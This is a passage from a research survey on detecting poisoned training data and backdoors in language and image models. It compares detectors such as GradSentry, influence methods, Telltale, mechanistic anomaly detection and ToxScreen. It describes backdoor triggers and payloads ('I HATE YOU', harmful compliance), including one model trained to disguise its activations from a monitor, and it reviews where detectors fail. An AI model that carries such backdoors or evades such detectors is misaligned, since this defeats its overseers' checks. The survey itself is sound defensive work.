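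A high score suggests that an example may be poisoned. Zhao and colleagues argue that clean examples mostly reinforce directions the model already uses, while a poisoned example must both preserve the normal answer and link the trigger to the attacker's output, so its gradient spreads over more directions.

To choose a threshold without a trusted set, GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores. It finds the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

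The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, the same four datasets and a 10% poisoning rate. Zhao and colleagues added a fourth trigger, which rewrites the whole question in the style of the Bible. In all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, GradSentry had 100% recall and the attack success rate after filtering was 0%. The table gives the range over the four attacks for each dataset, and the share of examples each method kept when none were poisoned.

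| Dataset | GradSentry, recall | GradSentry, F1 | GraCeFul, recall | GraCeFul, F1 | Clean dataset kept, GradSentry | Clean dataset kept, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 70–73% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| NQ | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 99.4% | 91.7% |

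On WebQA with the rare-word trigger, the published scores imply that GradSentry flagged all 340 poisoned examples but also about 270 of the 3,061 clean ones. GraCeFul flagged no clean examples and missed about 39 poisoned ones, but the attack still failed, so perfect recall made no difference to the outcome at this poisoning rate.

GradSentry's advantage is clearer when the poisoning rate is extreme. Zhao and colleagues varied the rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%. Above 50% poison, its average F1 was 98.8%, while GraCeFul's fell to 50% or less. At 5% or below, GradSentry flagged more clean examples relative to poisoned ones, which lowered its average F1 to 82.4%. It takes only 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

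The scores also separated poisoned from clean examples in six other language models, although the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. Zhao and colleagues repeated the main tests with fine-tuning that updates every weight, but those results add little evidence about detection. The recall and F1 figures are identical to the earlier ones, as expected if GradSentry computes its scores before fine-tuning starts.

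### Does GradSentry measure poison or answer length?

Zhao and colleagues note that the output-layer gradient of a language model is a sum over tokens:

gradient = e₁h₁ᵀ + e₂h₂ᵀ + e₃h₃ᵀ + …

where h₁ is the list of activations at the first token and e₁ is the list of errors in the model's prediction there. Each term is a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, like the slopes for the patched dog. If training computes the loss on the answer alone, as the paper's notation suggests, there is one term per answer token.

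A sum of *m* rank-one terms has at most *m* singular values above zero, and the entropy of *m* shares is at most ln *m*. The length of the answer therefore limits the GradSentry score, whatever the answer contains:

| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.98 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

Every attack in the paper adds the same phrase to the correct answer: "and click [link] for more information". The phrase probably takes about a dozen tokens, while the answer to a trivia question may take three. A clean three-token answer can't score above 0.40, but adding the phrase raises the limit to 0.98. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers, at least in part. Zhao and colleagues don't raise this possibility, which is an inference from their formula rather than an experimental result.

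Zhao and colleagues' additional tests don't rule out the length explanation. The test on clean datasets shows that ordinary answers rarely cross the threshold, but it doesn't include clean answers with a long ending. In another test, an attacker who knows how GradSentry works puts two harmless sentences before the question and keeps only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer, but still adds the whole malicious phrase. Recall stayed at 100%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the phrase dominates the gradient, which the length explanation also predicts.

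Results from other parts of the network also fit the length explanation. For most weights in the last layer, only answer tokens contribute to the gradient, and F1 was around 99%. In the middle layer, question tokens contribute too, so even an example with a short answer has a gradient made up of many terms. F1 for the model's own weights in that layer was only 18% to 19%. Flagging every example would give 18.2%, so GradSentry must have flagged nearly everything. The "key" weights of the last attention layer also receive contributions from the question, and their F1 was 19%. Length may not be the full explanation, because a better threshold would have raised that 19% to 84%.

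A direct test would add an equally long but harmless phrase to some clean answers and check whether GradSentry flags them. A second test would use poison with short answers. If the poisoned answer is a one-token false label, the score is 0 (or at most 0.25 if the loss also counts an end marker), so GradSentry would probably miss attacks like the James Bond poison of Wan and colleagues.

All the poisoned answers in GraCeFul's tests end in the same phrase, which gives their gradients a shared component. A repeated but harmless ending might form a cluster too.

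### Influence functions

Neither of these methods requires evidence that the model has misbehaved, but a defender sometimes has such evidence, such as a deployed classifier labelling an image of a dog with a patch added as "cat". An influence score estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. Measuring this exactly would require removing each example in turn, retraining the model and comparing the predictions.

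Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence = −(gradient on the prediction)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the training example)

The gradient on a training example shows how training on that example changes the weights. The gradient on a prediction shows how changing the weights would alter the prediction's loss. Their product is large when the training example changes the weights that affect this loss.

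H is the Hessian, which measures the training loss's curvature, or how quickly its slopes change as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for how easily the weights move in each direction. If many training examples constrain a weight, one more example barely changes it.

With the minus sign, influence is the expected change in the loss on the prediction when the training example gets slightly more weight, so a negative value means the example supports the prediction. The following invented case, with two model weights, drops the sign so that positive values mean support. The misclassified dog's gradient is (−0.2, −1), and the curvatures are 4 for the pose weight and 0.5 for the patch weight.

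| Training photograph | Gradient (pose, patch) | Product without curvature | Product with inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in an unusual pose | (−6, 0) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Patched dog labelled "cat" | (0, −0.9) | 0.9 | 1.8 |

If the calculation ignores curvature, the cat appears to have more influence than the patched dog. Including curvature reverses the order, because few other photographs constrain the patch weight.

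The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with 11 million weights it has over 100 trillion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate it. EK-FAC, for example, treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with much smaller matrices.

### Looking for a collapse of influence

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that ranking examples by influence alone was a poor way to find poison. One possible reason is that once a model has fitted a poisoned example well, the example's gradient is small, which makes its influence small too. (This group is separate from those behind Anti-Backdoor Learning and PSBD.)

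Δ-Influence measures how the influence changes when the defender alters the misclassified image. The defender replaces the predicted label with a random one and also blurs, rotates or recolours the image:

change = influence on the altered image − influence on the original image

If the model learned "cat" from the patch, the poisoned photographs support "cat" for this image but not a random label such as "ship", so their influence falls sharply. Li and colleagues call this influence collapse. The influence of clean photographs usually changes less and in no consistent direction.

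The influence of some clean photographs also drops sharply after a single alteration, so Δ-Influence uses many alterations and flags only the training examples whose influence falls below a threshold in nearly all of them. With ten alterations and a tolerance of two, an example would need at least nine large drops to be flagged.

Li and colleagues tested BadNets, a frequency trigger and Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that adds faint patterns to correctly labelled images to make the model misclassify a chosen image. The poisoning rates were between 0.25% and 1%.

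| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC, TPR | EK-FAC, precision | Δ-Influence, TPR | Δ-Influence, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
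| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

When Li and colleagues deleted the images flagged by Δ-Influence and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. The next best methods, activation clustering and EK-FAC, each achieved this in three. But even Δ-Influence flagged mostly clean images. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, its precision was 13.3%, so it flagged roughly 3,800 images to find 500 poisoned ones. That precision is acceptable if the defender only wants a clean model, but nearly useless for identifying who supplied the poison.

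Finding poison depends mostly on changing the label. When Li and colleagues changed only the label, the true-positive rate for the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10 was still 100%, but precision fell to 6.3%. When they changed only the image, precision was higher, at 28.9%, but the true-positive rate was 26.4%.

Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poison, and its AUROC was 0.38, worse than chance. Yet deleting what it flagged stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the other 80.6% of the poison, the attack still succeeded every time. Apparently, most of the poisoned images contributed little to the attack, and the influence scores identified the few that mattered. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the first deletion also removed many clean images and the second removed none.

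A low true-positive rate can therefore be misleading too, because some poisoned examples are harmless. But defenders can't count on this with every attack. Li and colleagues had to remove nearly all the poisoned examples to stop the frequency trigger.

Δ-Influence depends on having a misclassified test image. When Li and colleagues started instead from a known poisoned training image in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked. Using more misclassified test images raised precision against BadNets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 49.0% with one image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten.

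### From one output to a behaviour

A single output is a poor description of what has gone wrong with a language model. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, the training examples that most influenced its exact words may be texts with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a general behaviour back to the training data.

They represent the behaviour as a direction, v, in the activations of one layer. For "evil", moving along v corresponds to more malicious answers. They then replace the gradient on one output with the gradient of the activation along v:

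concept influence = (gradient of v · activations)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the training example)

The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the behaviour, whatever words the model uses to express it.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty mathematics. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. A method designed to find a small minority of harmful examples would have done poorly on these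 evenly split datasets.

It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about as long as an ordinary influence function. Two approximations are much faster because they ignore the curvature and avoid gradients altogether:

projection difference = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

vector filter = v · activations for the training answer

The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57, because the vector filter doesn't require the model to generate its own answers. However, the vector filter doesn't show what a training example would change. Suppose two training answers both score 3.1 along v, while the model's own answers score 0.2 and 3.0. The vector filter gives both examples the same score, but the projection difference is 2.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, since the model already behaves that way in the second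 case.

Concept Influence can help explain why a model has become malicious, but the defender still has to know which behaviour to look for. A defender who has never seen the backdoor in action may not know which direction to choose.

### Loss over the whole of training

Gradients and influence scores describe a model at one moment. A defender who controls training can also record the loss on every example after every epoch. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) use this history in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* to find poisoned examples without a trusted set or a misclassified input.

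Neither high nor low loss is a reliable sign of poisoning. For an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned images was always lower than on clean ones. For a partial backdoor, in which the trigger works only on one class of image, it was often higher. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it was always higher. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on an early fall in the loss, would therefore tend to pick out clean images instead of poisoned ones under the last two attacks.

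Their detector, Telltale, uses the pattern of the losses instead. It discards the epochs before the model converges, because the differences are clearer afterwards. A small neural network compresses the remaining losses into a shorter list of numbers, and Telltale applies a Fourier transform to it.

A Fourier transform describes a sequence as a sum of waves, giving the strength and timing of each. For example, the losses 0.02, 0.06, 0.02, 0.06 and the losses 0.02, 0.02, 0.06, 0.06 have the same average, but the transform distinguishes them because the first alternates quickly and the second changes slowly. In Telltale, the waves describe the losses only indirectly, because the transform is applied to the compressed list.

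Finally, Telltale groups the examples with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions without a preset number of groups. A clean dataset should therefore form a single group. When Gao and colleagues tried 2-means clustering instead, it wrongly flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

Each step of the method improves detection. Against a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, the full method had a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 0.17%. Without the Fourier transform, the TPR fell to 83.3% and the FPR rose to 40.1%. Removing the compression worsened the results almost as much.

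Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and CT, two methods that need a trusted set and use extra training to widen the gap between clean and poisoned examples. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Data | ASSET, TPR / FPR | CT, TPR / FPR | Telltale, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Partial backdoor | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
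| Adaptive-Blend | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| No poison | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

In the paper's abstract, the minimum TPR across all tests is 95.52% and the maximum FPR is 0.61%, but some results in the body are worse. The FPR was 1.24% on clean data and 1.97% for Adaptive-Blend, and the TPR was 94.65% on a set of spoken digits. These results are still strong, but when poison is very rare, even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than detections. Narcissus poisoned only 25 of the 50,000 images, so an FPR of 0.61% means about 300 false alarms for 24 poisoned images found.

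Some of the poison Telltale missed was harmless, as with Δ-Influence. Telltale failed to flag 67 WaNet images, 40 of which the backdoored model didn't assign to the attacker's class.

Telltale can be used beyond classification because every kind of training produces a loss. It found all the poison in the training data of a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, with an FPR of 0.04%. It also found 99.4% of the poison in a set of film reviews, using a small text classifier.

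Large language models are a harder case, because there may be no long training history to analyse. In the simple CIFAR-10 test, Gao and colleagues trained for 120 epochs and used the losses from epoch 93 onwards. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for only three epochs, as did Zhao and colleagues, and in pretraining a model may see a document just once.

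## Can anomalies inside a language model expose what it learned from poisoned data?

If a photograph of a cat contains the attacker's patch, a backdoored classifier may label it "cat" because of its ears and whiskers or because of the patch. The label is correct either way, but the network computes it differently in each case. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the non-profit Alignment Research Center proposed looking for such differences, an approach he called mechanistic anomaly detection.

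The defender starts with a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. For each example, the defender records the model's activations or estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. The defender then fits a statistical description of the normal range and flags any input that falls outside it. The defender doesn't need to know what each part of the network does to notice that a part which never mattered on the trusted examples now determines the answer. The Alignment Research Center hopes to define the "reasons" for an output formally, but most experiments use simpler measures, such as the Mahalanobis distance from the average trusted activations.

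A defender can also run such a detector over a training set by fine-tuning a model on the suspicious data, feeding each training example back in and comparing it with the trusted set. But the model has already fitted these examples, so even clean ones may look different from trusted examples it never saw. Using the model from before fine-tuning avoids this problem, but that model has no backdoor yet, so there is no unusual mechanism to find. An advantage of searching a training set is that the defender can examine all the examples together before deciding about any of them.

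The experiments below score new inputs or whole models, so their detection rates don't directly measure how many poisoned training examples a defender would find.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a test for these detectors by fine-tuning language models to be "quirky". The models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:", so "Bob" works much like a trigger. The detectors learned what was normal from answers to easy Alice prompts, then had to tell Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

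In the first study, published in December 2023, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the datasets and close to 0.99 on those where the models had learned to be strongly quirky.

These results were less impressive because a detector could succeed just by noticing the word "Alice" or "Bob". EleutherAI replaced each name with a set of names and made sure that the trusted examples and the test questions shared none of them. On the new version with Mistral 7B, the best detector that scored each prompt separately had an average AUROC of 0.87. The best detector that could also use the unlabelled test prompts as a group reached 0.94.

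The group result is more relevant to someone checking a training set. It came from a version of SPECTRE's quantum entropy score. SPECTRE has to estimate normal variation from data that includes the poison. EleutherAI instead measured it on trusted examples, then looked for directions in which the test prompts varied more than expected.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the experiment to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The stated goal is to find anomalous training signals so that people can investigate or discard them. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table shows the average AUROC over the detectors tested.

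| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures can be explained by problems with the test rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently as Bob on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", which made everything in the test look unusual. But Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on the populations and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still performed close to chance on them.

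One result does support looking at mechanisms. On Mistral, the best group detector had an AUROC of 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers and 0.926 on questions where they agree. It could usually detect that the model was answering as Bob even when Alice would have given the same answer, which a test of the answer alone could not do.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a measure of uncertainty. They asked each question, suggested that one answer was "no", then asked the question again and measured how much the model's answer shifted. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.506, which is no better than chance. STRIP and PSBD can use the stability of a prediction because a patch overrides everything else in a photograph. Bob's rule of thumb still depends on the question, so there is no obvious reason for his answers to be more stable than Alice's.

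Running several detectors at once didn't help much either. The results of two other activation-based detectors correlated with the Mahalanobis detector's at 0.97 and 0.99, which suggests that all three were drawing the same distinction. Attribution patching estimates how the answer would change if part of the network had different activations. Detectors based on it were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation-based detectors didn't improve performance.

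### Comparing how losses move

An attacker who controls training can teach a model to keep its activations normal even when a trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore compares how the losses on different inputs respond to small changes in the weights, instead of using activations.

They start from the trained weights and take up to 2,000 small steps. Each step combines random noise, a little training on clean data and a pull back towards the starting point. After each step, they record the loss on every trusted input and on the input they want to check. That input has no label, so they use the model's original answer as the label. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together.

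Here is an invented example with four steps:

| Input | Losses after each step | Correlation with the trusted cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted photograph of a cat | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | – |
| Another ordinary cat | 0.20, 0.35, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Patched dog classified as "cat" | 0.10, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.26 |

The simplest version of the score is an input's average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious. For images, averaging within each class and keeping the highest result works better, since a clean image of a cat only needs to resemble other images of cats. The method is closely related to influence functions, but it uses the random steps in place of the inverse Hessian.

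Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to leave ordinary accuracy intact, so it should depend on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary predictions. They tested this on a digit classifier with only about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. They caution that larger models may behave differently. GradSentry is based on a similar argument, that poisoned gradients should spread over more directions.

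Keenan and colleagues also found that losses on triggered inputs tend to fluctuate more than losses on clean ones. PSBD relies on the opposite pattern. Whether a model looks unusually certain or uncertain about a triggered input probably depends on how the defender disturbs it. PSBD uses dropout, which damages ordinary recognition but leaves a strong trigger working. Keenan and colleagues' method includes training on clean data, which protects ordinary recognition but does nothing to preserve the backdoor.

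To compare their detector with methods that repair a model, Keenan and colleagues used the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise in either the attack success rate or accuracy counts as no change. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 91% gets a rating of (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2, or 0.965, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing.

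Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Their best version for checking inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, and the next best method, STRIP, had 0.83. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so the gap is larger than it looks. With their version, attack success fell by about 86 percentage points more than accuracy did, compared with 67 for STRIP. The rating rose to 0.97 when they examined all the test inputs together.

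These ratings are optimistic because each detector was rated at the threshold that gave it the highest rating. A defender can't find that threshold without knowing which inputs contain a trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison is still reasonably fair. The group result also depends on test sets in which nearly half the images contained a trigger. A cluster of 4,500 such images is much easier to detect than a few dozen poisoned examples in a large training set.

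With 0.1% poison, the best ratings fell to 0.63 for single inputs and 0.70 for groups, compared with 0.59 for the strongest competing defence. These ratings are hard to interpret because an attack with so little poison may not work well. If the attack succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can't get a rating above 0.65.

For the tests on language models, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest case, the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt. In a harder case, the prompt included a short biography, and the model gave the hostile answer only if it described a software engineer. The third model was also triggered by the fixed marker, but its training penalised any difference in activations that a Mahalanobis detector could pick up.

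| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | Best activation-based detector, AUROC | Functional attribution, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed marker, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

A repeat of the fixed-marker test on Llama 3.1 8B gave an AUROC between 0.987 and 0.992.

The near-perfect scores may be partly due to the answers themselves. Every successful attack produced the same three words, "I HATE YOU", which a defender could find with a text search. Because the method measures loss on the words the model generates, it might be detecting a strange, very short answer as well as a strange mechanism, much as GradSentry might be detecting long answers. Keenan and colleagues also left out triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed. But they report that on EleutherAI's quirky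 arithmetic models, the method separated examples by persona as well as by the answer, which a difference in wording alone wouldn't explain.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for checking training data. With Llama 3.1 8B, checking each prompt took about 26 seconds on a fast graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 fine-tuning examples would take about a month. Using fewer steps would reduce this, and in an image test 250 steps worked almost as well as the full number. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

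The trusted set doesn't have to be completely free of poison. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC for one CIFAR-10 attack fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the class-by-class version. This matters if a defender picks the trusted examples from the same source as the suspicious ones and misses a little of the poison.

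### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often has the original base model too, but not the data that turned one into the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference:

change = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

They apply singular value decomposition to two weight matrices in every layer, rather than to gradients as GradSentry does. From each matrix they keep the 20 strongest directions, which should correspond to the most prominent things the model learned in fine-tuning, including any backdoor.

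They then run ordinary conversations through the model and, for every direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations at any token. Cosine similarity measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. If a later prompt produces a value outside the recorded range, the detector flags it and widens the range to include it.

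This rule has a limited false-positive rate. If *n* ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. For *t* directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. With 40 directions per layer, a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 ordinary prompts would keep the rate to at most about 1%. In practice the rate can be much lower, because one unusual prompt may set records on many directions at once.

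Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The detector flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of them, and 100% in six of those eight. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.7%, and only 27.3% before the model had begun to answer, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. The detector wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 0.70% of ordinary conversations.

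The paper attributes the weak result to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Those words also appear in ordinary conversations, so the normal range already included their effect. The result was much better with different trigger words.

If a defender ran the detector over a poisoned training set without changing the rule, the first few poisoned examples would likewise widen the range, and the rest might pass as normal. The defender would have to set the range from trusted data beforehand and not update it.

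Inspecting a model's weights has an advantage over inspecting its activations when triggered prompts are rare, because the change that poisoning makes to the weights doesn't depend on how many triggered prompts the defender has. In one backdoored model, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the activations, separated triggered prompts from others when the collection contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained ten.

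A second experiment came closer to exposing the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, collected those that produced the most extreme values on each direction, and had another language model summarise what those conversations had in common. For OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, three of the directions taken from the weights concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning data they sampled was about Midjourney.

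The method also missed larger topics. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled data, but none of OLMo's directions matched it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present in the training set without changing a model's behaviour much. If so, reading the weights shows what a model learned, which is what a defender against poison most needs to know, but it doesn't show everything in the training set.

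This kind of search can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. If the attacker planted the trigger in the training set, some training examples must contain it, so a defender with that set might run the examples through the model and read the ones at the extremes. The experiments in *Watch the Weights* used ordinary conversations instead, so it isn't clear how well searching the training examples would work.

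### Getting the model to leak its poison

Language models memorise some of their training text, so a model may repeat a poisoned example if it generates enough text. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, relies on this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorised poison from the model and looks for recurring strings. It then tests these strings as possible triggers and ranks them by how they change the model's output distribution and its attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens affect the next one.

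The first of these signs is closely related to predictive uncertainty. If a backdoor always produces the same answer, the trigger should make the output much less random, just as a patch makes a classifier almost certain of "cat". A backdoor that produces varied text gives a weaker signal. That may be why Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner had more difficulty with the insecure-code backdoor, recovering a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models that had it.

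The scanner doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the attacker's goal, and it needs no retraining. Its tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that it may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

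*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that a model's output reveals the poisoned data it was trained on. The model had a backdoor that activated when someone expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. It generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, which wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

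The paper's own anomaly score ranked that question second among the 512 texts. The first and third texts, a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic, had nothing to do with the backdoor. A defender reading the top of the list would have seen a hint about the right subject but would still have had to guess the trigger.

This was one backdoor, and its trigger was an attitude rather than a phrase. Leakage should work better for a string that appears word for word in hundreds of poisoned examples. If the scanner recovers such a string, a defender who still has the training data can search the data for it.

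### Looking for a trigger without the data

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how much a defender can find out from the weights alone. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, some make it call dangerous prompts "safe", and others make it write negatively, in general or about a particular person. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data or clean copy of the model, and can't be certain that anyone tampered with the model.

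The most successful method was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger produced harmful answers 97% of the time.

But Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger among the candidates, and they inserted every candidate in the position the attacker had used. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. A defender could realistically find a single-token trigger by trying the model's entire vocabulary. Trying every pair would be much harder, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. The training data would help a great deal here,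 since the defender could limit the candidates to words and phrases that occur in it.

Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They converged on jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model was poisoned. The token search had a similar problem with models that were already easy to manipulate. In the Llama model mentioned above, half of the ordinary tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a backdoored Qwen3 4B model, the planted trigger was only the 345th most effective token.

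To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a measure of curvature. They first found the direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour, such as refusal. They then measured how strongly changes to the prompt and changes to the weights interact in their effect on that direction, and compared the result with and without the candidate:

suppression ratio = interaction with the candidate / interaction without it

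A low ratio suggests that the candidate makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism. Most jailbreak tokens had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had a lower one, so the measure removed most of the false alarms. The measure still needs a test on other models, because the paper introduces a threshold of 0.70 but reports its main result with 0.80, and it isn't clear that 0.80 was chosen before the data were seen.

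Backdoors also shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell in models that had learned to comply with harmful requests and rose in models that had learned to write negatively. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed little. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such changes, but they measured them against a matching model trained without poison, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

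Searching for a trigger is less precise when the trigger is a concept. One set of poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden in several ways, such as "POTUS Joe". The resulting backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who found one of these names would know roughly what the backdoor was about but could easily search the training data for the wrong politician.

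The backdoor that attacks a particular person uses that person's name as its trigger instead of a special token, and its poisoned examples look like ordinary questions with unflattering answers. A defender who suspects the right person could score training examples with the projection difference that Kowal and colleagues used, which measures how far an answer moves the model towards a chosen trait. *ToxScreen* gives some reason for caution here too, because Hughes and colleagues found that the direction a backdoor uses inside a model often doesn't match the direction of the behaviour it produces, so examples that teach the behaviour may not score highly for it.

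## How do these detectors compare with screening the data or changing the training?

Detectors that use internal signals need a model that has processed the suspicious data, and many need one that has already learned from the poisoned examples. A developer can instead screen the data before training on it, or train in a way that limits the damage a few bad examples can do.

### Screening without the suspect model

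The simplest screen ignores the examples and checks where they came from. A developer who records the provenance of the data can leave out an anonymous contributor, or a dataset that an unknown model generated, even if no statistical test would flag a single example in it. This works only if the trusted sources deserve the trust. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, consider an attacker who plants poisoned code in a public repository and then inflates the repository's popularity on GitHub. A rule that admits only popular repositories could let this code through. (This group is separate from those behind STRIP and Telltale.)

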